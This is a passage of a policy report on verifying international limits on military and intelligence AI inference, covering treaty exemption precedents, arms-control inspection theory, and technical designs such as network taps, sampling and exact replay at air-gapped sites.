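Older treaties provide some evidence of what happens after governments agree to an exemption. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) account for and inspect their nuclear material. The treaty bars these states from having nuclear explosives but not nuclear-powered submarines, and navies do not want inspectors near their reactors. Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, lets a state withdraw material from these safeguards for permitted military uses such as submarine reactors.

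The state must first tell the IAEA about the activity and confirm that it will not use the material for weapons or break a promise of peaceful use. The two then agree on the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply, and safeguards resume once the material returns to peaceful use. The state must keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material, but the IAEA does not approve the military activity or receive classified knowledge of it.

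Australia and Brazil are the first states to seek such arrangements in earnest. Under the AUKUS pact, the United States and Britain are to supply Australia with sealed reactor units containing highly enriched uranium, and Australia has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. Brazil is building its own reactor and making its own low-enriched fuel. Its equivalent clause is in a four-party agreement with Argentina, the IAEA and the two countries' joint inspectorate. The IAEA has to decide at what point in Brazil's chain of domestic plants safeguards should give way to secrecy. China has objected to the Australian plan and wants all IAEA members to have a say in it. By late 2025 both sets of talks had gone on for years without an agreement, so there is no record of how the exemption works in practice.

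Under a similar clause for AI, a verifier would learn the number and type of chips that an agency had withdrawn from monitoring, and the dates. Checking the chips on their return would be harder than checking uranium, which the IAEA can weigh and analyse, because a chip looks much the same whatever it has computed. The nuclear precedent also does not cover the hardest cases. The treaty's five recognised nuclear powers all have nuclear submarines, but none of them needs paragraph 14, because the treaty does not oblige them to accept safeguards. If an inference limit excused the leading military powers in the same way, it would not apply to the systems that rivals worry about most.

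The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, has a softer rule. Article 48 of its constitution allows states to keep "their entire freedom" over military radio installations, but requires those installations to follow the rules on distress calls, harmful interference and frequencies "so far as possible". A military station that also carries public traffic must in general meet the ordinary requirements for that service.

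Armed forces have their own reasons to cooperate, since they also need clear channels, and anyone with suitable receivers can detect a transmitter that interferes with others and often locate it. These incentives don't work when a military wants to cause interference. Jamming that Baltic states and Finland attribute to Russia has disrupted satellite navigation in the region for several years, and the ITU can urge a government to stop but cannot compel it. Governments have also invoked Article 48 when ITU officials asked whether the satellite frequencies those governments had reserved were in use, and in 2022 ITU members adopted a resolution on the practice. A promise to limit inference "so far as possible" would be weaker still, because neighbouring countries cannot detect a computer running a language model the way they can detect a radio transmitter, and an agency gains little from its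 own restraint.

In climate reporting, exemptions and optional disclosure have left gaps in the data on military emissions. After pressure from the United States, governments negotiating the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 agreed to exclude emissions from multilateral military operations under the UN Charter from national totals. The totals also excluded emissions from fuel for international shipping and aviation, some of it military. The 2015 Paris Agreement has no military exemption, but it does not require governments to report military emissions separately. The UN's reporting categories include military fuel, but governments may combine the figure with other sources or withhold it as confidential, and many publish little or nothing.

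In 2022, 25 years after the Kyoto Protocol, few armed forces published usable emissions data, so outside researchers estimated the total. Scientists for Global Responsibility and the Conflict and Environment Observatory, two British organisations, found that armed forces and their suppliers cause about 5.5% of global emissions, with a range from 3.3% to 7%. They took emissions per head from the armed forces that do publish usable data and multiplied by the number of personnel elsewhere. They then added estimates for vehicles, aircraft and supply chains.

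An earlier study by the same organisations put the carbon footprint of the EU's armed forces at 24.8 million tonnes for 2019, while member states had reported about 4.5 million. Much of that gap comes from definitions, since the estimate includes weapons manufacturing and the official figure mainly covers fuel. Climate negotiators at least have national fuel statistics, which include much military fuel under other headings. Chip sales could similarly show roughly how much AI capacity a country has, but not how much of it the armed forces use, or what for.

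Exemptions did help these agreements attract members. Nearly every state belongs to the ITU and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and some would probably have stayed out if membership had opened their warships or military radios to inspection. Treaties can cover military sites, as the Chemical Weapons Convention and New START did, but those agreements dealt with objects that inspectors could count or sample. Negotiators of an inference limit would have four main ways to draft the clause:

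| Drafting type | Examples | What the owner of the example site would owe | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exclusion | EU AI Act, Article 2(3); defence under the Council of Europe convention | Nothing, as long as the use stays military | Other states cannot confirm that the use is military |
| Exclusion judged by the state itself | National security under the Council of Europe convention; the 2020 US order; in part, IAEA paragraph 14 | Nothing, or a count of exempt chips if negotiators copied paragraph 14 | The government that benefits decides how far the exemption reaches |
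| Duty to comply as far as practicable | ITU Constitution, Article 48 | Compliance when operations allow | The duty is weakest in a crisis, when use is likely to be highest |
| Full coverage | Article V of the draft by Scher and colleagues | Registration, monitoring and approval before moving chips | Governments may refuse to join, or may hide sites |

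## Why states refuse to open secret systems to inspection

Even a treaty without a military exemption would depend on governments letting verifiers in. A government that refuses will usually cite security, and its rivals will tend to suspect a violation. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why a state that is complying might refuse too. Monitoring has to reveal enough to convince the rival that the state is complying, but not so much that the rival could use the information to attack it or win an arms race. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. If every inspection thorough enough to reassure the rival would also endanger the inspected state, the two states cannot make a deal that would benefit both.

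### When a deal can work without inspections

Coe and Vaynman model two states that bargain repeatedly over a dispute. One could secretly arm, and its rival could respond with war, sanctions or an arms build-up. In a deal, the first state agrees not to arm in return for better terms in the dispute. Under an inference limit, "arming" would mean secretly running more inference than agreed to gain an advantage, such as a stock of new cyber weapons.

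If there are no inspections, the rival has to rely on national technical means. Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal is then possible if and only if:

δ[λ + τc(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

- δ is the weight that both sides give to the next period compared with the present one.
- λ is the chance that one period of secret arming succeeds.
- τc is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded, while the state is closed to inspectors.
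- S is the surplus, meaning what the two sides together gain from the deal compared with what they would have if it collapsed.
- k is the cost of one period of secret arming.
- W is the value to the state of being newly armed.
- V is the value to the state of being caught and punished.

The left side is the most that a cheating state can expect to lose. The state loses the benefits of the deal if the rival detects its attempt to arm before it succeeds, or if the attempt succeeds, because in the model everyone can see that it has succeeded. The right side is what the state can expect to gain, minus the cost of trying.

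Suppose, using illustrative values that are not from the paper, that δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1, k = 0.05, S = 1 and W − V = 4. The right side is then 0.33. If the rival has a 0.1 chance of detecting an attempt, the left side is only 0.18, so the state would cheat and the deal fails. The deal becomes viable when the chance of detection reaches about 0.27. The rival doesn't need to catch every attempt, but the necessary chance of detection rises quickly with the advantage from cheating. If that advantage doubles, to W − V = 8, the necessary chance is about 0.72.

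Coe and Vaynman assume that a newly armed state would reveal its strength in order to bargain with it. This fits classified AI poorly, because an intelligence agency that had found a way into a rival's networks would keep quiet. If the state could keep both its new advantage and the benefits of the deal, the first λ in the formula would drop out, and the necessary chance of detection would rise from 0.27 to about 0.39.

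Detection without inspections is probably weak for an air-gapped site, because satellites can't show what the chips are doing. Any limit that depends on knowing this would need the owner's cooperation.

### How exposure can defeat a deal with inspections

With inspections, a deal has to meet two conditions. The first, a detection condition, has the same form as before:

δ[λ + τo(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

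Here τo is the chance of detection when the state is open to inspectors, and S and V take account of what the rival could do with the information it has gained. The other is an exposure condition, given here in simplified notation:

1 + δR − k + δ[λW + (1−λ)N] ≤ 1/(1−δ)

R is what the rival can expect from attacking with the knowledge it gained from inspections. N is what the inspected state can expect without a deal, after expelling the inspectors and arming. The left side adds these payoffs to the value of the current period. The right side is the total value of the dispute over all future periods, if each period is worth 1. If the left side is larger, no terms can satisfy both states.

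With δ at 0.95, the total is 20. Suppose that the rival expects 15 from a conflict, the inspected state expects 4 without a deal, and being newly armed is worth 8. These numbers match the earlier example, with a surplus of 1 and a W − V of 4. If inspections reveal nothing of military use, the left side of the exposure condition is 19.38 and a deal is possible. If inspections raise what the rival expects from a conflict to 16, the left side rises to 20.33 and the deal fails. The deal fails once the rival's expected value passes about 15.65, a gain of just over 4%.

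Better detection would not make this deal viable, because τo does not appear in the exposure condition. Even a rival that is certain the state is complying may do better by attacking, and it cannot credibly promise not to. Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspections exposed nothing useful, some level of inspection short of perfect would always support a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat.

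In the model, states also keep inspectors out to protect their prospects in a conflict, whether or not they have a violation to hide. Coe and Vaynman point out in their online appendix that without a deal, a state does this even when everyone knows that it is arming.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Iraq obstructed UN inspectors even though it did not have the weapons the United States was looking for. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It almost always obstructed inspectors at presidential palaces or at sites belonging to its Special Security Office. That office both concealed the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspectors could hardly investigate the programmes without learning how to reach him. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had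 penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' requests threatened the regime's security.

Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. A treaty that presumed a violation whenever a state refused access, as Baker and colleagues suggest for AI, could repeat that mistake. Coe and Vaynman go further and argue that there would have been no war in 2003 without the trade-off. That is harder to establish, because removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998.

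The period between the world wars shows how the trade-off between verification and secrecy can decide which weapons states limit. The great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to see in the shipyards. They made no such agreement on aircraft or armies, because civilian factories and conscripts could quickly be turned to war and only inspections would have given enough assurance. Inspections were feasible, since Allied inspectors had already checked similar limits in Germany. But Britain's Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover how far some stocks of war material had run down. Britain had guaranteed France's security against Germany, and ministers feared that France would stop believing the guarantee if it learned of the shortages. A government with a classified AI system that works badly might refuse inspection for the same reason.

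During the Cold War, the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but reached the SALT I agreement in 1972, after satellites had made it easier to count missiles without inspectors. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles needed inspections. In the early 1980s the United States had proposed inspections at any time and place, then concluded that it could not accept them on its own territory. The two sides agreed after narrowing the inspectors' access and protecting unrelated secrets. This suggests that better procedures can ease the trade-off between inspection and secrecy.

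The three arms races account for about 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but Coe and Vaynman selected them, and the spending figure doesn't show that the trade-off caused a similar share of all failed negotiations. Other conditions clearly matter too. In a later book, Vaynman (2026) argues that leadership changes and social unrest can make agreements between adversaries possible, some with intensive verification and others with very little.

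### What an inspector could learn at a classified AI site

No government has yet had to answer a treaty request to inspect its classified inference, so there is no record of refusals to test explanations against. We can still work out what the owner of the 10,000-chip example site would fear revealing. Few of these details are needed to verify every kind of limit, but an inspector inside the building might learn several of them by accident.

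| What an inspector could learn | Likely source | How a rival could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Site register or visit | Attack or sabotage the building, its power supply or its cooling |
| Capacity | Chip count or power readings | Estimate how much material the agency can process and how fast it could expand |
| Operational tempo | Dated usage logs | Recognise the rise in activity before a military operation |
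| Models used | Fingerprints or software inventory | Look for weaknesses in the same model, or put pressure on its supplier |
| Prompts | Stored questions or filter records | Find out what the agency is trying to learn and what it doesn't know |
| Targets | Names and places in prompts and retrieved documents | Warn the people under surveillance and look for the agency's sources |

Coe and Vaynman warn that inspections can expose "colocated" secrets, which are unrelated to the agreement but kept in the same place as the things it limits. A military or intelligence site usually has more of them than a commercial one. At the example site, they might include code-breaking computers in the next room or the identities of the staff. Coe and Vaynman see this problem reflected in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the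 military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. An AI agreement could similarly provide for close monitoring of commercial data centres and exempt the example site, but rivals would then have to accept not knowing what was happening there.

The United States would give up less secrecy than China by declaring its total capacity, because American suppliers have already published plans for classified computing.

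### The strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

Recent attacks help explain why a government would hide even the location of a data centre. In early March 2026, days after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, drones hit Amazon's cloud facilities in the Gulf. *Iran’s revenge* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, quoted Amazon as saying that two data centres in the United Arab Emirates had been "directly struck". A drone that landed near a third data centre, in Bahrain, also damaged it. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) also carried Amazon's account.

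Iran gave a military reason for attacking Amazon's commercial data centres. Iran's Fars News Agency called the Bahrain strike deliberate and said its purpose was "to identify the role of these centers" in enemy military and intelligence work (Kahn, 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). The American military runs some work on Amazon's cloud, but whether any of it ran at the damaged sites is unknown, and Amazon declined to comment on Iran's claim. Kahn described the attack as probably the first deliberate air strike on data centres in a war.

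Iran hit an Amazon facility in Bahrain again in early April, according to News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026), and its Revolutionary Guard repeated the military justification. Balents (2026) writes in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready* that the Guard also listed dozens of facilities run by Microsoft, Google and other American companies as targets. In July, Iranian state media claimed that cruise missiles had destroyed the Bahrain site. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* reported the claim without confirming it.

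In September, Amazon said it could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the Emirates, and that it had run out of ways to recover data stored only in Bahrain, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). The March drones may not have caused all of this loss, because other attacks followed. Most customers in the Emirates had moved their work to other regions by September, but an intelligence agency with a single air-gapped site could not simply move its work to a public cloud.

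An attacker can disable a data centre without hitting the chips, because it depends on cooling units and generators that usually stand in the open. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by Kahn, said that knocking out some of the chillers can take a site offline. A government with a register of its rival's AI sites would therefore have an inexpensive way to disable the rival's intelligence service at the start of a war.

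A treaty declaration would reveal more to an attacker about what a building is for. Iran said it was trying to find out whether the Bahrain centre did military work, and a register of military AI sites would provide that information in advance. The strikes do not show that a declaration would have made Amazon's sites easier to find, because the sites were large and Iran already knew where they were. For a large site that satellites can already see, the purpose may therefore be more sensitive than the location. A small or mobile system would also lose the protection of being hard to find.

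### Why AI is harder to inspect than nuclear material

The risks of inspection depend partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) grades 24 military technologies on two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Verifiers have to look more closely when distinguishability is low, and a close look is likely to reveal other secrets when integration is high.

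Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But nuclear technology is not built into many other military or civilian systems. In the 1960s, West German officials worried that inspectors would steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but not that they would learn about the country's armed forces. States could therefore accept intrusive inspections.

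Vaynman and Volpe call the worst combination, low distinguishability and high integration, a "dead zone". They placed five technologies there, including cyber weapons, modern drones and space technology since 1970. The only significant agreement on any of the five is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no standing verification system. American and Soviet negotiators tried several times to ban anti-satellite weapons, but a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the Space Shuttle. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a full ban would be impossible to verify and that inspections could expose military and civilian secrets.

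Vaynman and Volpe argue that SALT I, which limited intercontinental missiles, became possible largely because military missiles had moved into underground silos and no longer looked like space rockets. Coe and Vaynman attribute it more to satellites. The two accounts are compatible, since silos and satellites would both have made violations easier to detect without inspections.

Vaynman and Volpe extrapolate from their results when they expect AI to fall in the dead zone and its control to face "insurmountable challenges". They studied only weapons and the vehicles that carry them, and left out technologies that support other systems, as most AI on classified networks does. They also had in mind verifiers who examine the inner workings of military AI.

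If an inference limit capped a country's total chip capacity, a verifier would not need to know which chips were military, so low distinguishability would matter less. Integration would still be a problem, because someone would have to count chips on bases full of other secrets. A ban on certain uses fits the dead zone much better. The example site could switch within seconds from translating messages to searching for software flaws, using the same chips and model, and a verifier could detect the switch only by looking closely at the site's work.

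For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with them rather than the capability itself. Other states could then respond to an AI-assisted cyberattack without inspecting the computers behind it, but only after the damage was done. This would work less well for a ban on AI research, because the research might have no visible effect outside the site until a stronger model was ready.

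### How better monitoring can increase the fear of spying

Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that better technology can make states more reluctant to accept inspection, even though a good sensor could replace an inspector. His main example is an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. Monitoring those runs could show how quickly a state can mobilise its computing, where the bottlenecks are and which facilities do national security work. A verifier could also use the AI tools that find violations to extract such secrets from data that looked harmless when the state handed it over.

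A single chip-hour total from the example site would reveal little, but monthly totals could help a rival predict military operations. Suppose the site normally uses 2 million of its 7.2 million available chip-hours a month, but reports 5 million just before an operation. A rival could then watch for a similar rise and compare the reports with satellite images, power use and hiring. Because the agency cannot take its reports back, it also has to consider what future AI systems might infer from them.

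Daley describes a possible feedback loop. An inspected state that fears spying provides less data, which leaves its rival less certain about compliance. Opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of spying. Technical evidence can't settle how much uncertainty is acceptable. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Daley regards both numbers as political judgements. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

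This argument is drawn from history and has not been tested on an AI agreement. In Coe and Vaynman's model, better analysis raises both the chance of detecting a violation and the rival's prospects in a conflict. It makes a deal harder only if the second effect outweighs the first. Better satellites might improve detection without the state handing over any data. Daley accepts that some leakage is unavoidable and wants monitoring systems that separate information about compliance from the surrounding secrets, but he calls it conjecture that this can work against a hostile state.

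### When secrecy is an excuse

Governments also have reasons to exaggerate the danger of inspections. An agency may want to hide waste or stay free to run any model for any purpose, and outsiders can rarely check an objection based on "national security". Before the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Soviet political leaders concluded that their military resisted inspections more to conceal bureaucratic excess and incompetence than to protect Soviet power. They then accepted inspections that the military had opposed. Daley adds that people who want to prevent an agreement can demand impossible certainty and present it as a technical requirement.

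A state protecting real secrets and a state protecting its freedom of action would both refuse inspection, so the motive cannot be identified from Coe and Vaynman's theory alone. A government's response to a changed proposal is more informative. If it objects that inspectors would see its prompts, the other parties can offer a check that only counts chips. A government worried about its prompts should be willing to discuss that, while one that wants no limit at all is likely to find another objection. Agencies have more than one secret, though, so a single new objection proves little. Repeated refusals after the other parties have dealt with each stated concern would be stronger evidence that the government wants no limit.

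Negotiators can also compare what a government withholds from verifiers with what it already tells others. Amazon and Nvidia announced the size of their classified GPU order, so the United States could not plausibly claim that the size was too secret to declare, although it could still object to naming the sites. If a state also refused limits that its rivals could check without entering its territory, fear of espionage would be a poor explanation for the refusal.

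The sites a state protects are another clue to why it refuses inspection. Iraq concentrated its obstruction on sites connected with Saddam's safety, which fits the security explanation. But the palaces were also large enough to hide serious weapons work, so this pattern could not have shown at the time whether Iraq was protecting Saddam or hiding weapons work. The best evidence came from captured recordings, just as cabinet papers revealed Britain's worries about its empty stores. Negotiators seldom have such records when they are deciding whether to believe a state's reason for refusing.

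## What workload checks can show on an isolated network

Researchers have designed ways to check what a data centre computed without letting inspectors read the prompts or copy the model. If such a check worked at a classified site, a government could no longer refuse it on the grounds that inspectors would see its analysts' questions. But the designs are still largely theoretical, and the most detailed one assumes a commercial data centre that serves outside customers.

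### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues list four claims that a verifier would have to confirm: the declared work took place as described, it complied with the rules, the known data centres did no other large-scale work, and the state has no hidden data centres. A cheating state will target whichever claim is easiest to fake, so the system is only about as reliable as its weakest check.

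They describe six layers of evidence, each of which could in principle cover all four claims. Three are technical: security features built into AI chips, taps on network cables, and sensors that measure quantities such as power draw. The other three are human: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. The human layers could start soonest, but they work best when many people would have to keep a secret. A small deployment needs few people, and the state has vetted the staff at a classified site and can prosecute them for talking.

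Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) similarly judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Their estimate is relevant here because they assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty may have to cover it.

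### Recording, sampling and replaying the work

The leading design combines network taps with replay, which means running a sample of the recorded work again. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, specify the tap, and Harack and colleagues describe a facility where the replay could take place. At an ordinary data centre, the procedure would go like this:

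1. The two sides agree on a boundary around the chips and confirm that every cable crossing it runs through a tap.
2. The tap computes a hash of each group of data packets that passes. A hash is a cryptographic fingerprint, like those for model weights, and nobody can turn it back into the data.
3. The tap sends only the hashes to the verifier, and the inspected state stores the data.
4. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random.
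5. The inspected state delivers the data behind those hashes to a secure facility, along with the model and a record of the settings it used.
6. Computers in the facility confirm that the data match the hashes, then run the model again on the same input.
7. The facility releases only the result of the comparison.

The verifier already holds the hashes, so the inspected state cannot rewrite its records after it learns which ones the verifier wants to see.

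Neither side would trust a tap the other had built. Cankaya and colleagues address this with a passive optical splitter, a simple glass component that copies a light signal. The splitter gives the inspected state a copy of everything the tap sends, so the state can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving. The tap also standardises the format and timing of the traffic to make hidden messages harder to send.

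The equipment would be cheap compared with the chips. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that drives to store a year of outgoing data from a site with 100,000 GPUs would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. They think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months, but so far they have only simulated parts of it in software.

### What random sampling can catch

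If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a state misreports a fraction p of its records, the chance that k random samples are all honest is (1 − p)^k. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, a state misreports 0.1% of its records, and a verifier who checks 3,200 samples has about a 96% chance of catching it. The total number of records hardly matters, so 3,200 samples would work about as well for a very large data centre as for the 10,000-chip site in the example.

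Even a small share of prohibited requests can be serious under some limits. Suppose the example site handles 10 million requests a month, and 100 of them break a ban on developing cyberattacks. A random sample of 3,200 requests has a 3% chance of including any of the 100, and the verifier would need to sample about 300,000 to raise that chance to 95%. But 100 unreported requests would make almost no difference under a ceiling on total computation.

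The formula assumes that the verifier chooses samples at random, replay always exposes a false record, and every request left a record. The last assumption is the hardest to guarantee. If the site did a tenth of its work without recording it, all 3,200 samples could still match, and more samples would not reveal the unrecorded work.

Cankaya and colleagues rely on a tap that is meant to stop the results of unrecorded work from getting out. A state could still run secret work inside the boundary. They acknowledge that a verifier would also need evidence of how busy the chips were. One method is to add up the time that the recorded work should have taken and compare it with the site's capacity. In the earlier example, the analysts used 2 million of their 7.2 million available chip-hours in a normal month. The verifier would have to establish that the chips were idle for the other 5.2 million.

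Kimpson and colleagues found that power readings give only a rough answer. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses a finer measurement, the electric current that a chip draws. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026), a working draft of a complete verification system, Cankaya suggests that the verifier fill the memory of idle machines with random data and then ask for pieces of it at unpredictable moments. A machine that still holds all the data has no room for a model. Filling the working memory of a few hundred chips would take tens of minutes, and filling their drives would take hours. Nobody has yet shown that the verifier can tell from the response time which server holds the data. An agency might also object that it keeps spare chips for emergencies, and that clearing their memory for use would warn the verifier of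 a crisis.

### Exact replay of inference

Replay used to have a basic weakness because the same model can give slightly different numbers when it runs twice on the same input. Chips round their results at each step, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. *IMMACULATE*, an auditing method published in February 2026, therefore treats exact reproduction as infeasible and accepts results within a tolerance. But a tolerance lets a cheating operator explain away small mismatches and hide information in the model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that in the worst case, a site with 200,000 GPUs could leak a one-terabyte model this way in under three days.

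*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, June 2026) showed that most of the variation is not random. Two widely used inference programs, both unmodified, gave results identical to the last bit when the hardware, software and settings stayed the same. The exceptions came from routines for certain compressed models, because these routines add numbers in whatever order they arrive.

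Cankaya then wrote software that runs on ordinary processors and predicts how an NVIDIA chip will round. He tested it on Qwen3 4B, a small open model built from two kinds of block. For the simpler kind, the predictions matched every value on four types of chip, including the A100 and H100. For the more complex kind, they matched all 71 million values in a test on a 4,000-token text. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

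To make exact replay possible, the operator has to record five things:

- the type of chip
- the exact model weights
- how the work was divided among the chips
- the software versions
- how many requests the chips processed together at each step

With this information, the comparison has a yes-or-no answer, and the operator can no longer blame a mismatch on rounding. The verifier can also use a different type of chip from the inspected state's, which would help greatly if the United States and China were checking each other. The comparison even gives some evidence of whether the operator reported every request, because the number of requests in a batch usually affects the rounding, so an unreported request can cause a mismatch when the verifier replays the others. Some newer software gives the same result for any batch size and would remove this clue, so a treaty might have to specify which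 software is acceptable.

The check requires modest computing power. Cankaya considers 3,200 text sequences of 6,000 tokens each, from a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. Replaying them in a day would take about three server processors, or at least 30 with the extra work of imitating the chips.

The method has been shown only for inference on NVIDIA hardware, so it would not yet work for China's Huawei chips. The prediction software also doesn't cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token and include most frontier models. Cankaya expects he can extend it to these models, and all but one of those he tested gave repeatable results.

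An agency that adapts models to secret files would also need replay for training. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports exact replay of all 2,100 training steps tested, on pretrained models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a complete training run that anyone can reproduce exactly, but its core operations ran several times slower than usual.

Exact replay cannot show whether a request broke a ban on certain uses, so a person, or more likely an AI system, would still have to judge the content. Readers who commented on *A system overview* warned that an AI judge would raise many false alarms, and that verifiers might get used to dismissing its alerts, including those for real violations.

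### Where the boundary would go at an air-gapped site

Cankaya and colleagues assume that a data centre sends its answers to outside customers. At the example site, the analysts may work in the same building as the chips. If they do, a tap on the building's external links would record software updates coming in and perhaps a finished report going out, but no questions or answers. The owner would not need to smuggle out the results of undeclared work, because the people who want them would already be inside.

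The boundary would therefore have to run between the AI servers and their users, because the taps don't record answers that people read inside the boundary.

| Boundary | What the taps would record | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Around the building | Software, models and files that staff bring in or take out | Misses everything that analysts ask from inside |
| Around groups of AI servers | Every prompt and answer | Puts a device that a rival must trust on cables carrying secrets |
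| Between individual chips | The model's intermediate calculations | Involves huge volumes of data, and the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |

For inference, *A system overview* suggests drawing the boundary around groups of a few hundred chips. At 400 chips per group, the example site would need about 25 groups. The taps would handle passages from secret reports as well as the analysts' questions, because the retrieval software described earlier adds those passages to each prompt. The taps could record the traffic in encrypted form, but the agency would then have to keep the keys for later checks.

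The hashes would also have to cross the air gap. In the commercial design they flow continuously to the verifier over an optical fibre, the kind of outward connection an air gap is meant to prevent. The verifier could instead keep a recorder in a guarded on-site room and collect the hashes at intervals. *A system overview* leaves open where the verifier's equipment should be.

Hashes, like dated usage logs, could reveal when the site was busiest, so the taps would need to produce them at a constant rate. A rival could also guess the text behind a hash if the text is very short. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could recover a passage of fewer than seven tokens within a month, and they recommend hashing longer passages.

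### Who would hold the records, and where replay could happen

Under this design, the agency would keep its own prompts and answers, and the verifier would hold only hashes. Storage would not be a serious obstacle. A deliberately pessimistic estimate by Cankaya and colleagues, scaled down to the example site, implies that the site would produce at most 126 petabytes a year and need drives costing about €2.3 million.

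A bigger problem is that the agency would have to store its prompts for as long as the verifier might ask for them, instead of erasing them after each session. A spy who reached that archive could learn what the agency had investigated over the years. The agency could not delete even its most sensitive prompts, because a missing record counts as a failed check. Negotiators could let it withhold a small share of the samples, say 1%, but it could then hide violations of about the same size.

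Harack and colleagues propose replaying the samples in a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together, where neither can read the other's data. The example site would have to send encrypted intelligence prompts to a building that a rival had helped construct, and an intelligence agency would be very unlikely to agree to that. Harack and colleagues also recommend research on data centres in containers, which armed forces could move to undisclosed locations while the verifier kept monitoring them. This would keep the chips' location secret but would not protect the prompts.

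*A system overview* puts the replay room inside the inspected state's site, so secret data never leaves, even in encrypted form. The room might need only three racks of computers: one trusted by the inspected state, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All three would run the same check, and a result would leave the room only if all three racks produced it.

This arrangement is more plausible for classified work, but a computer that the rival trusts would still process secret text. Cankaya accepts that almost no leakage from such a room would be tolerable, since even a few bits could matter. The agency would probably insist that the computer never leave the building, so the verifier would have to check on site that nobody had tampered with it.

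The two sides would also have to agree on what the computers may test. To enforce a list of approved models, they could agree in advance to test only whether the approved weights produce the recorded answer. Enforcing a ban on certain uses would require testing what the prompts are about. If the verifier could keep those tests secret, a yes-or-no answer might reveal whether the agency was interested in a particular person. Letting the agency read the tests first would show it what the verifier was looking for. An agency might therefore allow classified prompts into an on-site replay room to check which model ran, but it is much less likely to let a rival test their content.

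### What isolation makes easier

An air gap helps with some parts of the problem because an isolated site has far fewer external links to watch than a commercial data centre.

Classified buildings also tend to have guards and shielding against stray radio signals. *A system overview* identifies such shielding as a gap at commercial data centres, because nobody yet makes suitable enclosures and power filters in large numbers. The verifier would still have to test the shielding at a classified site, because the inspected state controls it.

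Exact replay may also be easier to arrange. The accreditation inventory could supply much of the chip and software information that replay requires, and a static model is simpler to check than a commercial service that changes every week.

Governments could make future sites easier to inspect by separating AI computers from other secret equipment. Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI data centres out of sensitive military facilities and away from other kinds of computing, and they think states could adopt both rules within one or two years. The Pentagon could still follow this advice at the data centres it plans to build under AI Arsenal. Inspectors would then see fewer unrelated secrets, but the prompts would be just as sensitive.

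Verification devices at one classified site would provide no evidence about other sites. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests fitting them at selected government or military data centres, but acknowledges that rivals might then suspect that an AI race was continuing in secret at the others.

### Confidential computing and zero-knowledge proofs

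In confidential computing, a chip's built-in security features keep data encrypted in memory while the chip works and sign a statement, called an attestation, identifying the software it loaded. At the example site, the verifier could receive these attestations without seeing any prompts. Ansari considers the technology nearly ready for regulating companies and estimates that they could adapt existing systems within two or three years.

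A state that owns the hardware is a much harder case. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to one version of the technology, explains that users have to trust the chip maker and trust the host not to attack the machine physically. In an arms-control agreement, the host is the party under inspection. If the United States were that party, the chip maker would probably be American too.

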